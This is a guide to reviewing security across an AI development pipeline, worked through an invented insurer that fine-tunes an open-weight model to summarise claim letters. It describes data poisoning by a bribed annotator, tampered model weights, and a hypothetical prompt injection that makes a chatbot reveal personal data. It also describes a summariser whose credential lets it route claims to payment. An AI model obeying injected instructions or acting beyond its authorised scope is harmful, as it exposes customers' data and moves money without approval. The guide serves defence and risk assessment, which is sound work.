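# Securing an AI Development Pipeline from Data Providers to Deployment

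## What the review covers, and why checking each team alone falls short

A pipeline security review examines the whole process by which an organisation turns raw data into a working AI system. The **pipeline** is that process, together with the people and machines that carry it out. Most organisations split the work among several teams and outside firms, which pass data, code, trained models and passwords to one another. Each transfer is a **handoff**. Reviewers follow risk across the handoffs, asking at each one what the receiving team takes on trust and whether anybody has checked it.

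The example throughout is an invented insurer that wants software to summarise the letters customers send with their claims. It downloads an 8-billion-parameter open-weight language model (one whose developer lets anyone have a copy) and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on the insurer's own examples.

### The teams along the route

Data engineers start the work. They receive 400,000 letters from the claims archive, turn the scans into text, remove duplicates and carry out **sanitisation**, which means cleaning and checking data to remove errors, malicious content and material that the next recipient should not see. One example is striking out bank account numbers before letters leave the building. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines the term to cover only errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. Google's *Secure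 AI Development Primer* also uses it for removing personal identifiers, and a pipeline review needs both senses.

The engineers send 20,000 of the letters to a **data provider**, an outside organisation that supplies, labels or writes data for training or evaluation. This one is a labelling vendor with 120 annotators, who each summarise about 167 letters as a good claims handler would. The vendor sends back each letter paired with its summary.

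Those pairs go to the **modelling and science team**, the insurer's 12 people who choose data and methods, run experiments and train models. Training adjusts the model's **weights**, the learned numbers that make it up. The downloaded model has 8 billion of these, also called parameters. The scientists pass on a file of new weights and a report of the model's scores on letters they kept out of training.

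The **implementation team** is eight engineers who build the trained model into a product and run it. They receive the file and the report, then put the summariser into the claims software that 900 staff use. According to Google, different teams typically train the model and build the application even within one organisation, so most firms will have this handoff. The insurer also hires outside evaluators to test the system. They receive access to the model and perhaps some sample letters, and return their findings.

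The engineers on the **platform team** run the shared computers, storage and build tools that all the other teams rely on. They issue **credentials**, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program into a system, such as the key a training program uses to open the letter store. They also look after each **dependency**, meaning outside software that a project installs and relies on. A common example is PyTorch, a free library for training models.

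The route has loops in it. Scientists look at the letters on which the model fails and ask for more like them, and corrections that claims staff make this year may become training data next year. To look back along such a route, people need records. **Provenance** is a record of where a dataset, model or piece of code came from, for instance a note of who supplied the downloaded model and on what date. **Lineage** is a record of which data and code went into which model. With it the insurer can start from a bad batch of summaries and find every model that learned from it, or start from a misbehaving model and find the batch. (Google treats provenance as the broader of the two words, taking in signatures and details of the machines.)

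**Least privilege** means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. For example, an annotator can open the letters in the current batch but loses access when the batch is done. A **review point** is a step at which named people must approve a dataset, training run, model or change before it goes on, such as a sign-off on the 20,000 summaries before training begins. Being **accountable** for a task means answering for its outcome, while being responsible for it means doing the work. An annotator is responsible for writing a summary, and the insurer's head of data might be accountable for the whole set. However, published standards mostly assign duties to kinds of organisation, not to teams.

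### Three harms

Information can leak if somebody copies the letters from the vendor's computers, or if the model repeats a passage from its training data to a user who should not see it.

Data and models can both be altered. Deliberately planting data in a training set to change how the model behaves is called **data poisoning**. For example, an annotator who takes a bribe to leave injuries out of the summaries is poisoning the insurer's data. Accidents can have the same result, and Google counts a careless labeller or a bug in an automatic labelling tool as effectively a form of poisoning. After training, someone can also change or swap the weights file.

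The last harm is use beyond permission, where a person or program does something nobody authorised, often using access that somebody granted. For example, a summariser might approve payments because its credential also allows that. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government, lists a version of this as "excessive agency", where an AI system can take decisions or actions outside its intended scope.

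Security specialists more often sort harms into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies that scheme to AI. Leaks and alteration match the first two categories. The grouping in this review is closer to the one in the joint guidelines that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) published with British and American counterparts. Those guidelines list the effects of an attack as damage to a model's performance, unauthorised actions by users and the extraction of sensitive information about the model. This review's grouping leaves out plain outages, which the insurer's operations staff already watch for.

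### One letter

A customer writes to her insurer after a kitchen fire. She gives her name, policy number and bank details, and later mentions that she is diabetic and that her burns are healing slowly. She also writes, "Your adjuster told me on the phone that liability is accepted." She misunderstood the adjuster, who did not say this.

The data engineers' rule is to remove names, addresses, policy numbers and account numbers, and their software removes all four. The sentence about diabetes stays because it is free text and the rule covers only identifiers.

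An annotator at the vendor, who has signed a confidentiality agreement, writes, "Kitchen fire, burns, claimant diabetic. Liability accepted." A second annotator compares this with the letter and agrees. Both have done what the contract requires, but neither can open the claim file, so they couldn't have known that the insurer had not accepted liability.

The science team confirms that the file of summaries arrived complete and unchanged. The team then trains the model and scores it against summaries from the same vendor. A model that states customers' claims as fact scores well on this test because the reference summaries do the same.

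The implementation team checks the logins, scans the code and sees that the score is above the agreed threshold. One engineer notices how often "liability accepted" turns up and, for convenience, sends claims with that phrase straight to the payment queue. The summariser's credential already lets it write to the claim record, so the change needs no new approval.

Every team has followed its own rules, yet all three harms have occurred. A stranger's health details have gone to another company and into a training set. An unchecked remark is now treated as a decision. A tool that the insurer approved for summarising now moves money. One letter in 20,000 would hardly change the model by itself, but the annotators treated every such sentence the same way, and the model learns that pattern in training. Only experiments can show how many bad examples it takes to change a model. Nobody attacked the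 system, but a dishonest customer who guessed the phrase could profit from it the next day without touching the training data.

The problem arose because no check covered the meaning of the phrase. The data engineers could have compared the letters with the claim files, but they had no reason to because their work didn't depend on who had accepted liability. The implementation team had good reason to ask, but it could see only a score.

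Stricter input checks by each team would help in places. But according to the 2023 guidelines, people who take in a component from elsewhere, including firms that build it into their own products, usually lack the visibility or expertise to evaluate its risks. The eight implementation engineers, for example, cannot recover the annotators' instructions from a file of weights. Timing makes this worse. ETSI expects people to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and the UK NCSC cautions that vulnerabilities introduced in development spread through the rest of a system's life. Some checks therefore have to happen upstream, by people who know what the downstream teams will do with the result, and someone who can see both ends of the pipeline needs to arrange them.

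The case for reviewing the whole pipeline is based on expert guidance and on how the work is structured. There appears to be no controlled study comparing organisations that do this with organisations that check each team separately. The evidence for particular measures comes from standards, incidents and experiments on single controls, which deserve different degrees of trust.

### How AI development differs from ordinary software

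Much of the review covers ordinary computer security. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) start from the point that AI systems have much of the same risk as any other digital system. Their document supplements the general guide to secure software development from NIST, the US standards institute. They identify the blurred line between code and data as a difficulty specific to AI.

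The insurer's old claims software kept data and code separate. It stored each letter as data, and nothing a customer wrote could change the program's rules. In the summariser, the same letter can act as code in two ways. As a training example, it changes the weights and therefore how the software handles later letters. As an input after launch, it reaches the model in the same plain language as the insurer's own instructions, so a sentence in it may act as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Even the weights file, which appears to contain only numbers, may come in a format that can contain a program and run it when the file is opened. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore advise treating imported models as untrusted third-party code.

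Booth and colleagues changed NIST's list of practices to match. They extended the practice on guarding code against tampering to cover data, and added one, absent from the general guide, on confirming the integrity of training, testing and fine-tuning data before use. The UK NCSC says that whoever creates, processes and labels the data directly influences the model's behaviour. So 120 annotators at another company have something like a programmer's influence over the model, but few firms review annotators' work as they would review code.

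Reviewers also can't read the finished model the way they would read ordinary software, where they can find the line that sends a claim to the payment queue. Google observes that a model's behaviour depends on too many weights together to analyse by hand. Reading the weights in the insurer's model at one a second would take about 250 years. Testing helps, but it covers only the letters that somebody thought to try. A faulty model is also harder to fix than a faulty line of code, because it may need new data and new training. Google estimates that this takes weeks or months, depending on the size of the model and of the change. For the insurer, the slow part would probably be getting better summaries written.

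Good records make up for some of this, but they have gaps too. Booth and colleagues note that developers can track versions of source code well, whereas the final weights exist only after training, and it is hard to record every aspect of the data collection, processing and training that produced them. They ask organisations to record what their secure practices fail to cover.

The way researchers work also makes the pipeline hard to secure. In a NIST document, Booth and colleagues call AI development more of an art than an exact science, because developers repeatedly revise the model code, training data and settings. The insurer's 12 scientists cannot say in January which letters they will need in March. They have to read the letters on which the model fails, try other data mixtures and rewrite the training code, sometimes daily. The UK NCSC adds that much of the field grew out of academia,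 with its culture of sharing, and that a project begun in a loosely secured research environment can carry vulnerabilities that are hard to remove when it moves to production. Constant change also helps attackers hide, because a malicious edit to a dataset looks much like a legitimate update. Yet Booth and colleagues also recommend least privilege for models and training pipelines, permit only indirect access to weights and suggest that organisations consider barring people from the weights altogether. They leave each organisation to balance these restrictions against researchers' need for access, according to its own risks.

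### Where the approach comes from

The approach grew out of secure software development, which builds security into every stage of making a program instead of testing for it at the end. NIST's general guide to the practice, the Secure Software Development Framework, reached version 1.1 in 2022. In November 2023 the UK's NCSC and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published joint guidelines for AI, which follow that framework closely and run from design to operation. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), counted 23 endorsing agencies, and CISA (2023) stressed that the advice applied to all AI systems, not just the most advanced. NIST published a supplement to its framework in July 2024. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on the guidelines with 13 voluntary principles and added a phase for retiring a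 system. The government took the code to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which issued a specification in April 2025 and adopted the European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Because ETSI's provisions repeat the British code almost word for word, the two documents represent a single body of expert judgement. In the consultation behind the code, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, which shows support for having a code and a standard but not that following them prevents harm.

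## Mapping the pipeline and tracing risk along it

Reviewers start by listing what needs protecting, drawing how it moves and marking every handoff. They then look for threats, trace each one forwards and backwards along the pipeline, and rank what they have found. Ranking comes last because reviewers can only rank what is already on the map. For example, they can't rank the vendor's backup of the letters if nobody knows it exists.

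In a security assessment for machine learning systems, Microsoft suggests that security architects, machine learning engineers and a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) rate the threats together. The insurer should add a claims handler, because nobody else in the group would know what "liability accepted" commits the company to.

### Listing assets and drawing flows

An asset is anything whose theft, alteration or misuse would hurt the insurer. The insurer's list includes the letters, the summaries, the downloaded model, the new weights, the training code, the test letters, the logs and the credentials. Microsoft treats every subset of a dataset as a separate dataset that needs the same records and the same check for sensitive content as its parent. So the 20,000 letters for the vendor and the 500 that a scientist sets aside to study a failure each get their own entry.

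The reviewers then draw separate arrows for data and access. Data flows from the archive towards the claims software, but access often runs the other way. For example, the program that releases a new summariser fetches the weights from the model store. Microsoft warns of an attacker who breaks into an outward-facing part of the system and works backwards through the pipeline. At the insurer, someone who took over the claims software might find the credential used to fetch the weights. If that credential also allows writing to the store, the attacker can replace the model. Each access arrow therefore needs a label with the credential and what it permits.

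### Five questions at seven handoffs

The insurer has seven handoffs between the archive and the live software, counting the loop back from the logs. At each one, the reviewers ask what is transferred, who can read it, who can change it, who would notice a problem and who can stop the transfer. They base their answers on what the computers allow, because job descriptions are often out of date. To establish who would notice a problem, they need a named person and the comparison that person makes. If the answer is only that "somebody would spot it", they record that nobody would.

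| Handoff | What crosses | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who would notice | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Archive to data team | 400,000 letters with names and bank details | Archive staff, data engineers, platform team | Data engineers, on their copy | Nobody, unless the engineers compare the copy with the archive | The archive's manager |
| 2. Data team to vendor | 20,000 letters without identifiers | 120 annotators, the vendor's IT staff, any subcontractor | The same people | The vendor, from its own logs | The data team, until it sends the file |
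| 3. Vendor to data team | 20,000 letters with summaries | The vendor, data engineers, scientists | Annotators, their checkers, the vendor's IT staff | A claims handler who read a sample beside the claim files, which nobody does yet | The data team, by refusing the batch |
| 4. Public model site to science team | Weights, settings, sometimes code | Anyone | The developer, or whoever takes over its account | A scientist who compares the file with the developer's published fingerprint | The science team, or the platform team by blocking the download |
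| 5. Science team to model store | New weights and the score report | Scientists, platform team | Anyone whose credential can write to the store | The platform team, if it took a fingerprint when training ended | The platform team |
| 6. Model store to implementation team | The same weights and report | Implementation engineers, platform team | Anyone who can write to the store or edit the release program | Engineers, if they check the fingerprint; otherwise claims staff, from odd summaries | The implementation team |
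| 7. Application logs to data team | Full letters, summaries, staff corrections | Implementation engineers, data engineers | Customers, by what they write; 900 staff, by what they correct | Data engineers, if they check logs as they check new letters | The data team |

A fingerprint here is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file does. At handoff 4, it proves that the insurer has the file the developer published, but not that the developer trained the model honestly.

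The table shows two weak spots. At handoff 2, the insurer can't stop anything after it sends the file. At handoff 3, the data engineers can refuse a batch but need a claims handler to tell them when a summary is wrong. Deciding who is accountable for each handoff also decides who connects the people who can spot a problem with the people who can stop it.

### Copies and accounts missing from the map

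A map based on interviews shows the official route, but people under deadline take shortcuts. A scientist copies 500 letters to a laptop because the data store is slow. An engineer leaves a batch on a shared drive that half the department can open. Many scientists also work in notebooks, files that keep code together with its output. If a scientist prints ten letters in a notebook to check the text, the letters stay in the file, and everyone she sends it to receives them.

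Old credentials are easy to forget because they cause no trouble until somebody misuses them. A key from last year's pilot project may still open the letter store. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit, lists the abuse of existing accounts as a way in and notes that stolen credentials can let an intruder change models in production. It also lists notebooks and model stores among the places an intruder may move to next. Shared accounts make activity harder to trace, because if the data engineers all log in as "datateam", nobody can tell from the log which of them took a copy.

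Subcontractors are the hardest to see. The vendor might hire 30 of its 120 annotators through an agency in another country, and the insurer's map would still show a single box marked "vendor".

Reviewers can check much of the map against records. They can use 90 days of access logs to list every account that opened the letter store. If an account has no arrow on the map, either the map is incomplete or someone should remove the account. Reviewers can also search shared drives for text in the format of a policy number, and ask a scientist to repeat her last training run using only the recorded files. Any file she has to fetch from elsewhere is an unrecorded copy. These checks don't cover the vendor's computers, so the insurer has to ask the vendor about those and may have to take the answer on trust.

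Microsoft's rule is that if a model turns out to have learned from unrecorded data, the organisation should pull it from production until someone matches the data with a known dataset. At the insurer, 900 people could lose the summariser because of one scientist's private folder. That gives her good reason to record the folder before using it, but if she has already used it, she has just as much reason to keep quiet. The insurer would therefore do well to offer an amnesty while it draws the first map.

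### Choosing a threat list

Published threat lists save reviewers from relying on memory, but they have different gaps. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* separates threat-based frameworks, which describe what attackers do, from lifecycle frameworks, which follow the stages of building and running a system.

ATLAS is threat-based. Its July 2026 data has 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims such as getting in or stealing data, with techniques under each. It fits this pipeline well. One entry describes an attacker who changes the labels that an outside labelling service produces (handoff 3), and another describes a tampered open model that the victim downloads for fine-tuning (handoff 4). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explain the evidence label on each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, and "Realized", the strongest label,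 means attackers have used it in practice. Both supply-chain entries are labelled "Realized", while tampering with AI hardware is only "Feasible". An insurer can't tell from the label how often to expect an attack.

The catalogue also changes quickly. According to MITRE (2026), one project alone added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, so an old copy would miss much of the material on language models and AI agents. More importantly for this insurer, every entry begins with an adversary, so none would have led a reviewer to "liability accepted".

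NIST (2025) classifies attacks by type of machine learning, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The latest edition, numbered AI 100-2, is from March 2025. It is most useful as a shared vocabulary, for example when a scientist and a security engineer mean different things by "poisoning". Its diagram of attacks on generative AI omits supply-chain attacks because, as Cisco explains, they are not specific to a model. A reviewer who used only the diagram would miss handoff 4.

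OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has several lists, the best known being a top ten for applications built on language models. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) describes the 2025 edition as covering risks that arise from natural-language interfaces, document retrieval and the ability to act without supervision. This list suits the implementation team but barely covers how letters reach a vendor. OWASP also runs the AI Exchange, a much longer guide with a separate threat model for organisations that fine-tune a model, as the insurer does. It goes on to cover estimating likelihood and impact, assigning responsibility and verifying what outside suppliers do.

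Google's list of named risks, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), is organised by lifecycle stage, and two of the risks need no attacker. Unauthorised training data is data the organisation had no right to use, and excessive data retention is keeping data past its permitted period. The insurer could face either risk with 400,000 old letters. Google assumes that ordinary protections such as access control and network security are already in place, so a forgotten password isn't on the list.

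Microsoft's assessment covers many of these ordinary security risks. It adapts ISO 27001, a general standard for information security, and states a threat for each control, from data collection to disaster recovery. The threats include shared accounts, missing logs and contractors with too much access. The assessment is old enough that its table of attacks has no row for prompt injection.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that ATLAS, NIST and OWASP each cover only part of the problem. Cisco had a reason to find fault because it was introducing its own framework, but the gaps are real. For this insurer, reviewers can make a good first pass along the map with Google's stages and Microsoft's threat statements, using ATLAS for deliberate attacks. They then have to add misunderstandings between teams, which none of the lists covers.

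### Following a leak and a poisoned record

Suppose a customer writes her bank account number by hand in a letter, and the scanning software misreads one digit as a letter of the alphabet. The data engineers' rule looks for digits, so it leaves the number in, though a person reading the text could still guess it. The number crosses handoff 2 to the vendor, returns with a summary at handoff 3 and enters the training set. A scientist then prints the customer's letter in a notebook. There are now five copies outside the archive: the data team's, the vendor's, the returned batch, the training set and the notebook. The model may also have memorised the number, which could then appear in another customer's summary and later in the logs.

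Following the number forwards shows that nothing after the first rule would catch it, and that the insurer achieves little by deleting only the original. A second search by a different method, just before handoff 2, would protect every later step.

A claims handler might see an account number in a summary and be unable to find it in the customer's letter. To trace the leak back to its source, she needs a log showing which model version wrote the summary and a record of that version's training set. She can then look for the batch and the letter that the number came from. If the log leaves out the version, she cannot get past the first step. Microsoft lists this failure, in which nobody can locate the model involved in an incident, and recommends assigning a new version number every time anyone trains a model.

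For the poisoned record, suppose a dishonest repair firm pays an annotator to add "damage confirmed by inspection" whenever a letter mentions the firm. He does this in 40 of the 20,000 summaries. The data team finds the file complete. The scientists' scores barely move, because 40 summaries are 0.2% of the set. The fingerprints match at handoffs 5 and 6 because the weights are exactly what training produced, and those checks detect only changes made after training.

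If 40 examples are enough to teach the model the habit, the live software adds the phrase whenever the firm's name appears. Staff trust the software and leave, say, 300 false summaries uncorrected, which enter next year's training data through handoff 7. The insurer then has 340 false examples, 300 of them from its own software. If it discovers the bribe and deletes the annotator's work, those 300 remain. Microsoft advises treating data from live use as new data, without extending to it any trust placed in the system that produced it. The insurer can find the 300 only if each log entry includes the model version, which the bank account search also needed.

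The reviewers should also work backwards from the repair firm's goal, which is a payment. The firm could bribe an annotator, write the phrase in a letter, try prompt injection, or get a member of staff to enter false corrections. An intruder could also replace the weights in the store. A review that looked only for poisoned training data would leave four of these five routes open.

### Ranking the handoffs

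The usual way to rank threats is to multiply their likelihood by their impact. Microsoft's starter table rates poisoning as low in likelihood and high in impact, and gives the opposite ratings to extraction, which is copying a model by querying it many times. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, both threats score 3. The table also rates exploitability, which is low for poisoning and high for extraction. Including this as a third factor raises extraction's score to 9 and leaves poisoning's at 3.

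Other experts would rank poisoning higher. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, identified 31 classes of weakness in generative AI and judged those in training data to carry the greatest overall risk. They rated parts of a system, while Microsoft rated kinds of attack, so the two sets of ratings don't directly contradict each other. But an insurer would spend its money differently depending on which ratings it followed.

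A more basic problem is that multiplying frequency and severity ratings can put risks in the wrong order. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the grids that turn these two ratings into a priority. He showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two. Two people may also give the same risk opposite ratings. Cox concluded that organisations cannot allocate money effectively using the categories alone.

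*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses an example from Cox's work. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, so the leak with the larger spills would score high and the other medium. But the leak with the smaller spills loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the other.

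Risk matrices do worst when frequent events are mild and rare ones severe. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything under 0.5 counts as low, and the two always add up to 0.75. An event with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has one high rating and one low, so the matrix rates it medium. An event with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has two low ratings, so the matrix rates it low. Multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.035 for the "medium" risk and 0.14 for the "low" one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases because a reviewer who tossed a coin would do better.

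The insurer's handoffs fit this pattern. The next table uses invented estimates for four of them. Likelihood and impact scores both run from 1 to 5, with boundaries at 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% a year for likelihood and at £10,000, £100,000, £1 million and £10 million for impact.

| Problem | Chance in a year | Cost | Expected yearly loss | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff 2: letters leak from the vendor | 4% | £9 million | £360,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
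| Handoff 4: tampered model | 0.9% | £9 million | £81,000 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Handoff 3: bad summaries | 45% | £150,000 | £67,500 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Handoff 7: logs copied to the wrong folder | 60% | £20,000 | £12,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 |

The vendor leak ranks first by expected loss, and the misplaced logs rank last. Ranking by score instead puts the bad summaries first, the misplaced logs second and the vendor leak third. The two rankings disagree on four of the six pairs. The scores go wrong because each step up the impact scale represents ten times the cost but adds only one point. A leak at the vendor costs 450 times as much as a misplaced log file, but its impact score is only twice as high.

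It is less clear how often this happens with real risks. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's concern on infections from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as his argument requires, yet the matrix correctly separated low from medium risks on the recorded infections. The reversal appeared only after the researchers added four data points generated from a curve they had fitted to the records. They did confirm the poor resolution, since risks that differed a thousandfold all fell in the low category. They advised letting a matrix inform decisions but not drive them.

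Expected loss has a weakness too, because its probabilities, such as the 4% chance of a vendor leak, are guesses. The insurer can check how wrong a guess would have to be to change the ranking. In the table, the vendor leak stays first unless its chance falls below 0.9%, so it matters little whether the chance is 3% or 6%. The tampered model and the bad summaries are too close to rank. An insurer that could not survive a £9 million loss might reasonably put both of the £9 million problems above any with smaller losses. High, medium and low ratings are good enough for a first sort of a long list, but the top few handoffs deserve estimates in money, with a range. Spending and review points should then go to the handoffs that stay near the top across that range.

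### RAND's ranking of controls

A ranked list of handoffs doesn't settle which protections to buy. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) address this in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, written for the American research institute RAND. Their guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, divides the work into four phases (design, develop, deploy and operate) and sorts protections into 15 control families, such as access control, data provenance and logging. RAND deliberately repeats eleven of the families in all four phases because the same safeguard takes a different form in each. For the insurer, access control means deciding which scientists can open the letters during development and what the summariser's credential can do during operation.

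Within each phase, RAND ranks controls by how much risk they could remove. It weights threats from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) and calculates a weighted sum. In this kind of sum, a control's score is the total weight of the threats it addresses, so a control that addresses two threats with weights of 3 and 2 would score 5.

This avoids the coarse categories that Cox criticised, but overlapping threat lists can inflate a score. In the design phase, RAND lists encrypting data and restricting access to it as a single control that addresses five threats. Three of them, model theft, model stealing and model extraction, are nearly the same threat under names from different lists. Hardening cloud training systems addresses four listed threats, two of which are data poisoning under slightly different names. If every threat had a weight of 1, encryption and access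 control would lead by 5 to 4, but the two controls would tie at 3 once the duplicates were merged. RAND's actual order depends on more than a count, since it places penetration tests, with three listed threats, above encryption and access control, with five.

A plain sum also counts a partly effective control as fully effective. RAND lists training staff to recognise social engineering as a protection against prompt injection. Such training might help a little, but a claims handler who can spot a fraudulent phone call can't stop a model from following an instruction in a letter. Adding up separate scores also ignores overlap between controls. For example, encrypting a file removes less risk once few people can reach it.

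RAND presents its order as a starting point and cautions that an organisation's threats and existing controls may change it. Handoff 2, the most expensive in the insurer's table, is a good example. Encryption would protect the letters from a thief who stole the vendor's disks, but not from the 120 annotators, who have to read them to do their job.

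## Deciding which team is responsible for what

Someone at the insurer has to decide whether the vendor should have the letters at all. The data engineers send the file, but the scientists asked for the summaries, the purchasing department signed the contract and the security team checked the vendor's login system. Each of these four teams can blame another if the letters leak.

### Four published schemes

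The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is the most detailed attempt to prevent this. CoSAI's announcement lists Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026), so companies that sell models and platforms helped decide what their customers are responsible for.

The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It also defines eight roles, six of which supply data, models, model serving (running a model so that other software can use it), platforms, applications, and tools for building AI agents. The other two are the people who govern the system and the people who use it. The central rule is that every component should have exactly one accountable party.

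ETSI's European standard has three main roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators embed and maintain it, and Data Custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. An organisation can hold several roles at once. Of the 13 principles, 11 apply primarily to two or three roles, one applies to Developers alone, and one has no primary role listed. All three roles are responsible for sanitisation, according to their access to the data. At the insurer, the data engineers, scientists and implementation engineers all have access, so each team could reasonably expect another to sanitise the data.

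The Cloud Security Alliance, an American non-profit, publishes the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), a spreadsheet of security measures. It has five roles: model provider, application provider, cloud service provider, AI customer, and "orchestrated service provider", which supplies the platform that connects models to a company's systems. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the current version, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and marks who owns each one. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a review of the first version, explains that some controls belong to one party and others are shared.

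In their NIST document, Booth and colleagues address model producers, system producers (who build software around a model) and acquirers (who buy the result). They suggest a written agreement that specifies who does each task and how each party will show its work was done. They leave deployment and operation out of scope, which excludes most of the work on live logs and incidents.

The insurer fits into all four schemes several times over.

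| Scheme | Roles the insurer fills | Where the labelling vendor fits |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Six of eight: models, model serving, platform, application, governance, users | Data provider |
| ETSI | Developer, System Operator, Data Custodian | Perhaps Data Custodian, while it holds the letters |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Model provider, application provider, AI customer | No role of its own |
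| Booth and colleagues | Model producer, system producer | One of the "other third-party providers" |

### A chatbot that exposes personal data

CoSAI illustrates its framework with a hypothetical attack. Someone uses prompt injection to get past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot, which then reveals personal data from a database it can read. Four parties are responsible for different parts of the failure.

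The model provider is responsible for how easily the base model follows injected instructions, and for describing its known weaknesses in the document published with it. The platform provider is responsible for infrastructure protections that limit how far the damage spreads, such as separating customers' processes. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a procedure for incidents.

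Dividing responsibility between the parties lets them ask which layer's controls failed and who has to repair each one. CoSAI expects that without this division, the model provider will blame the configuration, the platform provider will blame its customer, and the application team will blame the model.

This works well for four companies with contracts between them, but less well when one company fills most of the roles. If the insurer's summariser fails in the same way, and an instruction hidden in one letter makes it print another customer's bank details, the developer of the downloaded model is responsible for documenting the model's known weaknesses. The insurer is responsible for nearly everything else, because it fine-tuned the model, runs the computers, built the application and decided which claim records the application could read. The framework doesn't divide that responsibility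 among the insurer's science, platform and implementation teams, so they can still argue over it.

### How well the rule of one accountable party holds up

The rule holds where CoSAI applies it most directly, in four tables in the framework's appendix that assign 17 components, such as integration security and computing infrastructure. Every row in these tables has exactly one accountable party.

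None of those tables has a column for data providers, though they are one of the eight roles. Their listed duties include checking quality and tracking provenance. Elsewhere in the appendix, CoSAI makes model providers track data from its raw form to the finished model. If a bribed annotator slips 40 false summaries into a batch, both the vendor and the insurer had a duty to catch them, and the tables don't show which of them is accountable.

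Another table shows how responsibility changes with what a customer rents, from a finished application to infrastructure as a service, where the customer rents bare computers and runs everything else itself. In the infrastructure column, the table marks all five layers "customer-owned" in the customer's row and "provider-managed" in the provider's row. These labels contradict each other, because CoSAI defines the first as giving the customer full accountability and the second as meaning that the provider owns and operates the layer. A more detailed table later in the appendix sensibly divides responsibility for the platform layer. The customer looks after the operating system, model serving and monitoring, while the provider looks after computers, storage and networks. An organisation would be better off writing this split into a contract itself than copying only the summary table.

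The appendix also lists the evidence each layer's accountable party should keep, and it names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. This may not break the rule, since a layer contains many components and each could still have one owner. The guidance on AI agents is harder to reconcile with the rule because, for the most independent agents, CoSAI gives the agent platform's provider and the application developer "shared accountability" for how the agent behaves, which is a single activity.

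The fine-tuning row matters most to the insurer. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for doing it. If "model provider" means the company that released the open-weight model, the accountable party doesn't know the insurer exists. The insurer could itself count as the model provider, because the definition includes those who tune models, but it also refers to modifying models for distribution, and the insurer doesn't distribute any. Since the definition leaves this unclear, the insurer should state in writing that it is accountable for fine-tuning.

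Experts disagree about this point too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, one of whom described a consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities and disagreed with it. The expert argued that the weakness is in the whole system and that whoever deploys the model has to manage it. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the insurer has little choice but to take on that work, since nobody who gives away a model will repair the insurer's claims software.

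### How far the schemes reach inside an organisation

All four schemes mostly divide work between organisations rather than between teams. Booth and colleagues give high priority to defining security roles for model development, operations and data science, and to reviewing them periodically, but they let each organisation choose the roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026) recommends naming specific people or teams to fix each audit finding, which assigns responsibility only after an auditor has found a problem.

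CoSAI offers a template for an internal committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each layer. The lead for the model layer comes from vendor management, which suits a company that buys its models but would leave the insurer's 12 scientists, who train the model, off the committee.

Two other works come closer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* uses a RACI chart, which marks who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. *SecMLOps* (2026) assigns security duties by job. Business stakeholders set the policy, data engineers build defences into data handling, and a security role leads incident response. Although *SecMLOps* proposes a design and does not study how firms actually divide the work, it is the best starting point of these works for the insurer, because an insurer would recognise the roles from its own staff list.

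### Who practitioners think owns the problem

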